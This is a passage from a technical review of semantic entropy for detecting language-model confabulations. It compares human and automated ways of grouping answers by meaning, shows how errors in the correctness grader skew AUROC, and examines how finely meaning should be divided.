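One can also compare the judge's partition with a person's, instead of multiplying up error rates. McCabe and colleagues did this in 2025 with POTATO, their set of 131 questions written by GPT-4-turbo. Each question, such as "Name a continent on Earth", asks for one answer but has several correct ones. One question, about pieces by Beethoven, has hundreds. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning, which gives 4,950 pairs of answers per question.

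They measured the agreement between partitions in three ways:

- **Pairwise agreement (PA)** is the share of pairs that both partitions put together or both keep apart.
- **The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI)** leaves out the pairs that both keep apart. It is the geometric mean of two shares: how many of the judge's matches the person accepts, and how many of the person's matches the judge finds.
- **Normalised mutual information (NMI)** is the mutual information between the two partitions divided, in its usual form, by the average of their entropies. It is 0 when one partition gives no information about the other.

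Each measure penalises different mistakes. For example, a person might group the ten answers about the composer's birthplace by mutual entailment, with seven for Vienna, two for "Austria" and one for "Salzburg".

| Judge's grouping | PA | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits "Vienna" from "Vienna, Austria" | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Merges "Austria" with Vienna | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Merges everything | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 |

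The judge in the last row is useless, but it has a higher FMI than the judge in the first row, whose only mistake is to treat two names for one city as different. The last judge's NMI is zero.

McCabe and colleagues tested bidirectional entailment with two judges. One was GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers. It used the 2024 study's prompt to judge them. The other was a version of the newer DeBERTaV3, which saw the answers without the question. They also tried two clustering methods on embeddings. DBSCAN uses a radius set by the user to find dense groups of answers, and HDBSCAN adapts to regions of different density. The table gives averages over questions, which the paper divides by whether the person found one meaning or several among the answers.

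| Judge | PA, several | PA, one | FMI, several | FMI, one | NMI, several | NMI, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
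| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

On questions with several meanings, even the best judges disagreed with the person about roughly one pair in six. The two entailment judges score nearly the same on pairs, but GPT-4o-mini scores clearly higher on NMI. DBSCAN with a small radius does about as well as either. At the widest radius, its FMI is still 0.79 but its NMI drops to 0.27, as one would expect from a judge that merges too many answers. McCabe and colleagues chose DeBERTaV3 for the rest of their work because it performed about as well as the language model and cost less.

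The one-meaning columns are harder to trust. When the person puts all the answers in one group, pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge keeps together. This share should rise with the DBSCAN radius, because a wider radius should join more answers, but it falls from 0.80 to 0.76 at the widest setting. NMI also falls, from 0.65 to 0.25 over the whole range of radii. This may be because of how the comparison counted answers that DBSCAN leaves ungrouped, or because the averages include questions with several meanings.

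At face value, DeBERTaV3 kept 89% of same-meaning pairs together and GPT-4o-mini kept 80%. These shares were measured after clustering, so they already include the compounding of errors, and raising them to the ninth power would be wrong. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits can push the score up, while a small sample biases it downward. The two errors can partly cancel, so a score may be about right even when both are present.

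### How far do people agree with each other?

The POTATO comparison relies on one person's sorting. Where the judge and that person disagreed about a pair, a second person might have sided with the judge. Without a second set of labels, there is no way to tell how much of the gap between 0.84 and 1 is the judge's error.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) used three annotators to build a reference set of entailment labels and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. It then chose a smaller DeBERTa model as its judge because that model was the most accurate on MacGyver, a dataset of problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. Choosing the judge this way is sensible because one that handles trivia answers well may do badly on long descriptions of how to fix something.

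*Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) collected ten human annotations of each relation for every sentence pair. Agreement was highest for contradiction, at 94%. For entailment, the work cites 84% agreement on SICK, an older dataset, and its own result was consistent with that. For both relations, annotators agreed more often that the relation was absent than that it was present. This matters for semantic entropy because the judge must find entailment to merge two answers.

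The 84% for people and GPT-4o-mini's 0.84 on POTATO come from different texts and tasks, and neither is corrected for chance. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the judge is as good as a person.

Agreement also depends on what people are told to look for. Turney and Mohammad (2014), in *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, labelled the same word pairs under two definitions of entailment between words. They agreed on 81% of the pairs when the definition was based on the relation between the words, and on 89% when it was based on whether one word could substitute for the other. They suspected that the substitution definition is more objective but leaves out important cases. If so, they agreed more under that definition because it narrowed the question.

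In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, whether a person agrees with the judge would depend on the instructions the person is given. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge put these answers in separate clusters, and the method flagged a confabulation. The judge had correctly applied its rule of mutual entailment, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues thought the difference was probably irrelevant here. A person told to check for mutual entailment would agree with the judge, but a person asked whether the two answers give the same information for practical purposes might not.

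### Is disagreement noise?

If people disagree only because some of them are careless, the remedy is to collect more labels and take the majority. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied this disagreement in 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels for each pair. Each label was entailment, neutral or contradiction.

In one example, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of the 100 labels, 25 were entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Two labels picked at random would agree only 36% of the time, and no judge could match more than 49 of the 100. Strict entailment reduces the disagreement because it treats neutral and contradiction alike. With the labels split 25 to 75, two picked at random would agree 62%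 of the time.

Choi examined how much of the disagreement comes from the logic of the sentences. Words such as "not", "most" and "only" change which conclusions a sentence supports, so people might make mistakes with them. A rule-based program found such words in 555 of the hypotheses and none in the other 2,558. Disagreement was somewhat higher in the first group. But Choi checked the program by hand on 300 hypotheses and concluded that its error rate could, in the worst case, account for most of the difference.

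Whatever its exact size, the effect explains little about individual pairs. The program's four classes of hypotheses accounted for less than 4% of the variance in disagreement, and a model with 20 logical features accounted for 5% on held-out pairs. The tourist-office hypothesis contains none of the words in question, yet its labels are split almost as widely as three labels can be. For semantic entropy, this suggests that looking for negations and quantifiers is not enough to find the contested pairs.

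Evidence also suggests that much of the disagreement is genuine. Choi cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that disagreement persists as more people label the same pair and isn't just noise around one true label. Choi also uses VariErr, a dataset in which a second round of annotation marked some of the first-round labels as errors. Of the 333 pairs with more than one label, 216 (65%) had no labels rejected in the second round. That round could have missed some errors, but carelessness seems to explain only part of the disagreement.

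These results probably overstate the problem for short factual answers. ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which three of the five original annotators agreed, so it leaves out clear cases. Few people would disagree about whether "Paris" and "London" are the same city, but disagreement is more likely over answers that differ in detail, like the two BSkyB dates.

In those cases there may be no single correct way to group the answers, and a majority vote can't always produce one. Suppose a model answers "1998" four times, "October 1998" three times and "1 October 1998" three times, and three people group these answers differently, each in a consistent way.

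| Person's view | Clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exact day makes a difference | 7, 3 | 0.611 nats |
| An answer must include the month | 4, 6 | 0.673 nats |
| The year is enough | 10 | 0 nats |

Two of the three people match "1998" with "October 1998", and two match "October 1998" with "1 October 1998", but only one matches "1998" with "1 October 1998". The majority verdicts are therefore not transitive, although nobody made a mistake. If the greedy algorithm used these verdicts, it would reproduce the first person's grouping if "1998" came first, the second person's if "1 October 1998" came first, and the third person's if "October 1998" came first.

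## Does a different judge make semantic entropy better at finding wrong answers?

Hoche and colleagues cite the 2024 *Nature* study as reporting only limited improvements from switching between existing judges. They think this is because none of those judges suited the task, and that the comparison of answers is the main limit on this whole family of uncertainty scores.

These two positions are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa with prompted GPT models, all of which used entailment to decide which answers mean the same. Switching between them changes how reliably the judge applies that rule, but not the rule itself. Hoche and colleagues also replaced the rule, using a judge that learns from examples which answers count as the same.

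### Four tests of existing judges

They began by testing three kinds of existing judge on pairs of answers whose relation they knew. The questions came from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches with short reference answers, and Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers.

A sentence encoder, which turns a text into an embedding, was given pairs of sentences that differed in one fact. A language model made each pair by changing one fact in a correct answer and keeping the rest. For example, it replaced Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace in a sentence naming the author of *The Origin of Species*.

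The second kind of judge compares the generating model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. Hoche and colleagues took the vector at the last token of each answer, so they looked for pairs of right and wrong answers that ended in the same four words. In one pair, the answers name different actors, Heath Ledger and Jack Nicholson, for the same film role. Such pairs are rare, and this test used 491 of them, compared with 1,000 pairs for each of the other tests.

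The remaining two tests used an NLI model and pairs of answers that should match. One test paired the shortest and longest correct answers out of twenty. The other paired a full sentence with the reference answer, which was just a name, such as "Paris". The table gives the average similarity on each test and the result for the encoder that Hoche and colleagues later trained.

| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Existing judge | Its score | Trained encoder |
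|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact replaced, wording kept | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different facts, same ending | No | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The existing judges do badly, but each was tested on cases designed around its own suspected weakness. The NLI model was not scored on the contradictory pairs, where it might have done well. Whether a judge merges two answers also depends on the threshold, so a similarity score of 0.91 doesn't by itself show that it would merge them.

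The third test is the most debatable. In its example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. As with the BSkyB dates, only the longer answer entails the other, so a judge that requires mutual entailment is right to separate them. Hoche and colleagues count the two as equivalent because both give the fact that the question asked for, which is a reasonable standard but a coarser one than mutual entailment.

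Even so, the NLI model made mistakes here. Its score is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. If it had recognised every entailment from the long answer to the short one, its scores would have averaged at least 0.5, regardless of the probabilities in the other direction. Its average was 0.29, so it missed many of those entailments.

A looser rule might fix part of this problem without a new model. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would group the two Darwin answers whenever the judge recognised that one entails the other. Hoche and colleagues used only the strict rule in their baseline.

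### Training an encoder on right and wrong answers

Their replacement doesn't need humans to label which answers mean the same. It relies on the fact that a model asked the same question several times often gives both right and wrong answers. Two right answers presumably mean the same thing, and a right answer must differ in meaning from a wrong one.

1. Llama-3.1-8B answers each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times.
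2. A grader, Qwen2.5-32B, compares every answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong.
3. Only questions with at least two right answers and one wrong answer remain, which leaves 1,720.
4. From each question, the procedure draws a triplet at random: a right answer $a$ as the anchor, a second right answer $p$, and a wrong answer $n$. It draws new triplets in every round of training.
5. Training adjusts a sentence encoder so that $a$ lies closer to $p$ than to $n$. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the loss for one triplet is

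$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n)-s(a,p)+0.2\bigr)$$

If the anchor has a similarity of 0.70 to the other right answer and 0.65 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.15. The loss is zero when the gap is at least 0.2, and the triplet then has no effect.

The encoder embeds each new answer together with its question, and two answers match if their embeddings' similarity exceeds 0.5. Twenty answers need twenty passes through the encoder, while comparing all 190 pairs in both directions takes 380 passes through an NLI model. Grouping the answers to one question and computing the score took about 0.03 seconds instead of 1.2.

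Most of the improvement from training on triplets comes from the wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues showed this with a related score, the entropy of the similarity table's eigenvalues, which doesn't require clustering. With the untrained encoder, its mean AUROC was 0.679. Training on pairs of right answers alone lowered it to 0.650. Adding answers to unrelated questions as the contrast raised it to 0.705, and adding wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. An encoder can tell answers to different questions apart by topic, but a right and a wrong answer to the same question often differ only in the fact they state.

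Hoche and colleagues found that the encoder kept about four fifths of its improvement over the untrained encoder when they trained and tested it on answers alone, without the question. The AUROC of the eigenvalue score fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

### How much the trained encoder helps, and where

The main experiment covers 18 pairings of model and dataset. Three language models answered questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and three models that accept images answered questions about pictures. The training used none of these models or datasets. For each question, the model gave twenty sampled answers and one greedy answer, built by choosing the most probable token at each step. Llama-3.1-70B graded the greedy answer.

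Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.610 with DeBERTa as the judge and 0.726 with the trained encoder, and it improved in all 18 pairings. Across seven uncertainty scores, the encoder improved the result in 120 of 126 comparisons. Three of the six exceptions involved kernel language entropy, and the other three involved a score based on token probabilities, in which the encoder only sets the weights.

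The size of the gain varies greatly between datasets.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy with DeBERTa | With the trained encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.263 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.231 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.090 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.051 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.031 |
| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.029 |

TriviaQA and WebQuestions account for about 70% of the total gain. The average gain on the other four datasets is 0.05. DeBERTa did especially poorly on the first two. With DeBERTa as the judge, the AUROC for Phi-3.5-mini on TriviaQA was 0.458, so questions Phi-3.5-mini got right tended to have higher semantic entropy than questions it got wrong.

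That baseline is far below what others have found with the same kind of judge. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* reports AUROCs between 0.767 and 0.791 for ordinary semantic entropy on TriviaQA, using four models of about 7 billion parameters. The prompts are a likely reason for the gap. Its prompts asked for answers as brief as possible and included five examples. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form, so their judge had to match short answers with long ones, which is where NLI models failed in the diagnostic tests. If that explanation is right, replacing the judge helps most when answers vary in length, and asking for short answers would give some of the same benefit.

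The effect of the similarity threshold also bears on the claim that the judge is the bottleneck. In the same experiment, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751, with the same encoder throughout. That difference of 0.095 is nearly as large as the 0.112 gained by replacing DeBERTa at the standard threshold of 0.5. How finely the judge divides meanings therefore matters about as much as which judge is used. A stricter threshold may help because pairs with one fact replaced had an average similarity of 0.45 in the diagnostic tests, so many of them probably exceeded 0.5 and were merged. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 even though 0.7 did better, because choosing the threshold by its results would have meant tuning on the test labels.

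Kernel language entropy used the same NLI model as semantic entropy but kept its probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no verdicts. One version had a mean AUROC of 0.682, which is 0.072 above semantic entropy. The comparison step had the larger effect in this experiment, but it was not the only thing limiting the score.

Hoche and colleagues also compared the trained encoder only with an NLI model, an untrained sentence encoder and hidden states, not with a prompted language model. The 2026 results show that the trained encoder beats DeBERTa under a strict rule on answers of unrestricted length, but not that it would beat GPT-3.5, the judge behind the best-known results for semantic entropy.

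### Three other replacements

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, kept an NLI model and added other evidence. Their clustering first groups identical answers, then merges pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.92. DeBERTa scores the remaining pairs, and the method merges those whose entailment score is at least 0.8. It then revisits the borderline pairs, giving each a cost that depends on whether the two answers share a cluster:

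$$\begin{aligned}\text{together:}&\quad 1-(0.3\times\text{similarity}+0.7\times\text{entailment})\\ \text{apart:}&\quad 1-0.7\times\text{contradiction}\end{aligned}$$

For example, a pair of answers with a similarity of 0.9, an entailment score of 0.8 and a contradiction score of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.17 if they are in the same cluster and 0.93 if they are in different clusters, which favours a merge. The method splits or merges clusters only if this lowers the total penalty by more than 0.1. The total is the average penalty within clusters plus the average penalty between them.

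The full method also rewords the question before sampling, but one comparison changes only the clustering. On questions without a supporting passage, the new clustering raised AUROC by between 0.016 and 0.042. With a passage, the gains were much larger, from 0.614 to 0.730 for Llama3-8B and from 0.533 to 0.706 for Qwen3-14B. These larger gains are less certain because the test used 500 questions and models rarely make mistakes when given the passage, so each AUROC depends on few wrong answers. Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores in this setting to the small number of wrong answers, but that alone would make an AUROC less precise without lowering it.

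*Embedding Semantic Entropy* replaces NLI with K-medoids clustering. It embeds each answer with its question, picks $K$ of the answers as representatives, and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. To choose $K$, it rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too spread out, then weighs how compact the clusters are against how far apart they are. Its mean AUROC over 20 pairings of model and dataset is 0.791, against 0.786 for ordinary semantic entropy. It did better in 16 of the 20 pairings. Three of its four losses were on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, possibly because sentences that differ only in a number have embeddings that are too close together.

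A gain of 0.005 is small beside the reported margins of 0.02 to 0.04 on each figure. The method also had an advantage because the paper tuned two of its settings separately for each model and dataset, choosing the values with the best AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. The results do support the paper's more modest claim that clustering embeddings can replace DeBERTa with little loss.

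They also show that a good AUROC reveals little about the clusters. The paper describes a search for $K$ that starts at two unless all the embeddings are nearly identical. If a model answers "Paris" nine times and "It's Paris" once, the method will make at least two clusters. If the answers are weighted equally, the score is then at least 0.325 nats, even though they all name the same city. Despite this defect, the method ranked questions as well as DeBERTa did.

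*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) also clusters embeddings, but merges answers when their average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. In its example, a model gives six answers about the third planet from the sun. The embeddings form three clusters, for Earth, Saturn and Mars, which is probably how most people would group the answers. Bidirectional entailment forms five, partly because it separates "I think it could be Earth" from "It is Earth".

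*SINdex* also changes the entropy formula. It multiplies each cluster's share by the average similarity inside the cluster before computing the entropy. Ten answers in one cluster with an average similarity of 0.97 then score 0.030 instead of 0. This small difference can affect AUROC because ordinary semantic entropy gives every question with a single cluster a score of 0, and AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a success. The new formula breaks those ties by how similar the wording is, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the judge.

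The table compares mean AUROC for the four replacements.

| Replacement | Pairings of model and dataset | Ordinary semantic entropy | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 18 | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Hybrid of embeddings and NLI | 6 | 0.705 | 0.774 |
| K-medoids on embeddings | 20 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
| *SINdex* clustering and formula | 16 | 0.788 | 0.845 |

The rows come from different models, questions and graders, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the four replacements is a prompted language model, and none of these studies used a 2026 frontier model to write or group answers. The largest model they used to generate answers has 14 billion parameters. These studies don't show whether a current frontier model, asked directly whether two answers agree, would make the trained encoder unnecessary.

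### How the correctness grader affects the comparison

Every AUROC in the table depends on labels from a correctness grader. A judge can therefore raise the AUROC by dividing answers the way the grader does, even if it is no better at recognising which answers mean the same.

Suppose a model is asked for a book's author and says "Charles Darwin" five times and "Charles Darwin, in 1859" five times, and the grader marks it right. On another question it says "Graz" eight times and "Munich" twice, but the correct answer is Linz. A strict judge that requires mutual entailment gives the Darwin question an entropy of 0.693 nats and the other 0.500, so the question the model got right has the higher entropy. A lenient judge that ignores the date gives the Darwin question 0, which correctly ranks it below the other. But if the first question had asked for both the author and the year, the grader would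 have marked "Charles Darwin" wrong, and the lenient judge's score of 0 would have missed an error that the strict judge's high score flagged.

Hoche and colleagues' encoder learns the grader's standard directly, because two answers count as equivalent in training when both get full marks. If the reference is "1998", then "1998" and "1 October 1998" will probably form an equivalent pair. For a question like "Name a continent", the same procedure would wrongly treat "Asia" and "Africa" as equivalent, since both are right but mean different things. For ordinary factual questions, the grader's standard may be just what a user wants. The higher AUROC is then a practical improvement, but part of it comes from choosing a suitable level of detail for comparing answers.

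Hoche and colleagues graded the training answers with one model and the test answers with another, so that the encoder could not benefit from one grader's quirks. Both graders still had the same task, which was to compare an answer with a short reference and ignore differences in wording. Hoche and colleagues call this task simple for a large language model, but they report no comparison with human grades.

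A more serious worry is that the encoder might learn which answers are right instead of which mean the same. It is never trained on two matching wrong answers as an example of equivalence. If it grouped right answers and scattered wrong ones, AUROC would rise, but the score would no longer measure agreement among the samples. Hoche and colleagues reply that training only compares answers with one another and that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input. They support this with one question about the capital of France, for which two sentences that name Paris have a similarity of 0.975 and two that wrongly name Madrid have 0.980.

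The reply is plausible, since a fairly small encoder is unlikely to have stored the answers to thousands of trivia questions from other datasets. But the evidence is two pairs of sentences, and the sentences in each pair use the same words in a different order. A better test would use many questions on which models repeat the same mistake in answers of different lengths. It would also check whether the encoder separates two different wrong answers, such as Madrid and Rome, because every contrast in its training included a right answer.

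#### When the grader is wrong

Graders make mistakes, and a single mistake can move AUROC in either direction. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.75, the wrong answers scored 1.1 and 0.7 nats and the right ones 0.9 and 0.3. If the grader marks the right answer that scored 0.9 as wrong, the AUROC rises to 1. If it marks the one that scored 0.3 as wrong, the AUROC falls to 0.33.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They first surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Of these, 61 used automatic graders, and only 14 of those had checked the grader against human marks. Ilia and Aziz then had people mark four models' answers to TriviaQA and AmbigQA questions, with 100 answers for each of twelve settings. They compared the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic marks.

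For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 when humans marked the answers. Using the better automatic graders instead, those with an F1 above 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), lowered it by 0.03 on average. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, they lowered it by 0.09, from 0.68. The best uncertainty scores tended to fall most. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.92 with human marks, and the better graders lowered this by 0.11. Even graders with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how closely they reproduced the ranking of the seven uncertainty scores found with human marks.

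These shifts are as large as most of the gains from replacing the judge, but they don't show that the gains are false. Ilia and Aziz did not vary the judge inside semantic entropy, and their human-based figures are also uncertain because they used 100 answers per setting. Grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty score also tend to pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which would shrink the difference between two judges. Errors could create a false advantage only if they were related to how a judge groups answers.

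Answer length could provide such a relation. Ilia and Aziz cite a 2025 study by Santilli and colleagues that identified length as a bias in both uncertainty scores and graders. The judge and grader might share this bias in *SINdex*, where Abdaljalil and colleagues used the same small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for both, with the same similarity threshold of 0.95. An answer counted as right only if its similarity to the reference exceeded that threshold.

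Suppose a model answers a question correctly every time, but in long sentences that are worded differently. The encoder may put these sentences in separate clusters, which makes the score high. It may also find the graded answer too unlike the one-word reference and mark it wrong. AUROC then counts this as a correctly detected error, although the answer was right and the encoder misjudged similarity both times. This is a real risk, because in tests by Hoche and colleagues, a different sentence encoder gave an average similarity of only 0.36 to pairs in which a full sentence and a bare name gave the same answer. *SINdex* reports no human check of its labels, so we can't tell how much of its gain of 0.057 came from such cases.

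The gains from the trained encoder are better supported. They appear in all 18 pairings and persist when the label depends on the majority of the twenty answers instead of the greedy answer, with semantic entropy's score rising from 0.626 to 0.761. But the same grader produced both sets of labels. Human grades on a few hundred answers of varying length would be a stronger test than another automatically graded dataset.

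### Errors that every sample repeats

No judge can help semantic entropy detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. If the model answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for Australia's capital, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten answers of "Canberra".

This puts a ceiling on AUROC. Let $q$ be the share of wrongly answered questions on which all the samples agree, and $z$ the same share among rightly answered ones. A judge that recognises the agreement gives all of these questions a score of 0. At best, every other wrong answer scores higher than every right one, which contributes $1-q$. A wrong answer that scores 0 can only tie with the right answers that also score 0, and each tie counts as half, so

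$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-q+\frac{qz}{2}$$

If all the samples mean the same for 30% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, the AUROC of semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.79 with any judge that groups the samples correctly. A judge could exceed this limit only by separating samples that mean the same, and by doing so more often when the answer is wrong. The worry about the trained encoder matters because an encoder that had learned to recognise truth could exceed this limit, though it would no longer be judging whether answers mean the same.

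Questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the 817 in TruthfulQA, should make $q$ large. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to compare semantic entropy with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models and far outperformed semantic entropy. On standard question answering, the two approaches tied.

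The probes do well because they use information missing from the sampled answers. The comparison is not quite even, since the probes learn from labelled right and wrong answers, and Cho and colleagues tested them on answers supplied by the dataset, not on text the models wrote freely. The probes also transfer poorly, with an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

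## How finely should meaning be divided, and can degrees of similarity replace a division?

Farquhar and colleagues give BSkyB's launch date as an example of their own method failing, because the judge separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave the full date as its main answer. Of the three further answers they print, two give that date and one gives only the year, so the entropy is 0.637 nats. The reference answer was "1998", so the model was right and the warning of a confabulation was a false alarm, whereas entropy over strings made the correct prediction.

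Whether the judge made a mistake depends on what the person asking wants to know. Someone compiling a year-by-year history of British television learns the same thing from both answers, but a lawyer who needs to know whether a contract of 15 September 1998 came before the launch needs the full date. Even for the lawyer, the split is a poor measure of uncertainty, because "1998" is consistent with 1 October and only leaves out the day. A model may leave out the day whether it gives one day a high probability or spreads the probability over many.

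Farquhar and colleagues say that clustering answers by meaning requires context and judgement, and that theories of meaning are contested. They expect many of the difficulties to disappear once the model and its use are fixed. Whoever applies the method must therefore choose how finely to divide meaning.

### Five candidate relations

Mutual entailment, the usual rule, merges answers such as "1 October 1998" and "October 1st, 1998", but very little else. A much looser rule merges any answers that do not contradict each other, but it is not transitive, as the Vienna example showed.

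One could also merge answers that have the same truth value. This relation is transitive, but applying it requires the correct answer, which the method is supposed to work without. It also produces at most two clusters, one true and one false. If a model gives ten different wrong years, they all go into the false cluster and the entropy is 0, although the model is plainly guessing.

A more promising approach is to group replies that give the same answer to the question. We can treat the question as a list of rival possibilities and merge replies that pick the same one. For the historian the list contains years, and for someone planning an anniversary it contains days. Giving the same answer is a transitive relation as long as every reply picks exactly one item, but some replies are too coarse to do that, as "the late 1990s" is for the historian and "1998" is for the person planning the anniversary.

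The last candidate merges two answers if they would serve a given use equally well, whatever the truth turns out to be. If they only had to serve it equally well given the actual truth, and answers were scored only as right or wrong, any two answers with the same truth value would merge. For someone who only wants to know whether the service existed before 2000, "1998" and "1999" are the same answer.

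The table applies these relations to four pairs, taking 1 October 1998 as the true date.

| Pair of answers | Mutual entailment | No contradiction | Same truth value | Same year | Same side of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1998", "1 October 1998" | split | merge | merge | merge | merge |
| "1 October 1998", "3 October 1998" | split | split | split | merge | merge |
| "1997", "1999" | split | split | merge | split | merge |
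| "1998", "the late 1990s" | split | merge | merge | unclear | merge |

Mutual entailment gives the finest of the five partitions. Answers that entail each other have the same truth value, pick the same possibility and are equally useful for their content. By the chain rule, a judge that applies it without error therefore gives a score at least as high as any of the coarser partitions. Mutual entailment is a sensible default because it needs no information about the user or the correct answer, but it causes false alarms like the BSkyB one whenever the user needs less detail than some of the answers contain.

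A user could avoid that false alarm by asking "In which year?", which would probably make the model leave out the day. If the judge is a prompted language model, it could also be told to ignore anything finer than the year. The prompt that Farquhar and colleagues gave their judge includes the question but doesn't specify the required level of detail.

### Long answers agree only in part

Unlike one-word answers, two biographies can agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth, and mutual entailment then puts them in separate clusters. Suppose two samples agree on any given claim with probability 90%, independently of the others. The probability that they agree on every claim is 35% for ten claims and 12% for twenty. Ten long samples will therefore tend to form ten clusters, with a discrete score of 2.303 nats, whether they differ in one detail or in everything.

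The problem also affects answers much shorter than a biography. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) measured a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of clusters for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD questions. Across five datasets, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged only 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B.

Loosening the rule causes the opposite error. Two biographies of the same person, one covering family and the other career, don't contradict each other, but they have nothing in common.

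To apply semantic entropy to whole passages, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They first considered regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions. This didn't work because a new sentence might turn to a different subject, so the entropy would measure uncertainty about what to mention next. They used this procedure instead:

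1. A language model breaks the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away its specific facts.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The judge groups the three answers together with the original claim, and the method computes the discrete semantic entropy of these four items.
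5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

With four answers, the entropy for one question can take only five values. It is 0 if all four agree, 0.562 if one differs from the other three, 0.693 for two pairs, 1.040 if only two agree and 1.386 if all four differ.

Farquhar and colleagues labelled the resulting 150 claims by hand and found 45 of them false. The method separated true claims from false ones better than two baselines that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true, but one baseline was slightly more accurate once the system refused the most doubtful 20% of claims. The test is small, and claims about the same person are probably not independent, so the size of the method's advantage is uncertain.

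#### The choices that this adds

Breaking the passage into claims makes each comparison easier, but it requires several new decisions about how finely to divide, starting with the size of a claim. "She studied chemistry in Leeds from 1931" could be one claim or three. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with the model's division in every case, but other divisions might have been just as reasonable.

The wording of the questions then sets the level of detail, since "When did she start at Leeds?" can be answered with a month but "In which year?" cannot. Farquhar and colleagues call question generation the main source of errors, because some questions were badly aimed and others missed obvious parts of the claim. They generated six questions instead of three to improve coverage.

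Averaging also gives every question equal weight. Suppose only one of the six questions about the Leeds claim concerns the year, and its four items all differ. If the items for each of the other five questions agree, the claim scores 1.386/6, or 0.231. Another claim, with one answer that differs from the other three items on every question, scores 0.562. This score is more than twice as high, even though the first claim could well contain an invented year.

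Several answers of "unknown" mean the same thing, so a judge would group them and the entropy would be low. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treated refusals separately, setting the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

Farquhar and colleagues chose a looser matching rule for the biographies, which would have merged "1998" with "1 October 1998". Their study therefore used two levels of granularity, and the BSkyB error occurred under the stricter one.

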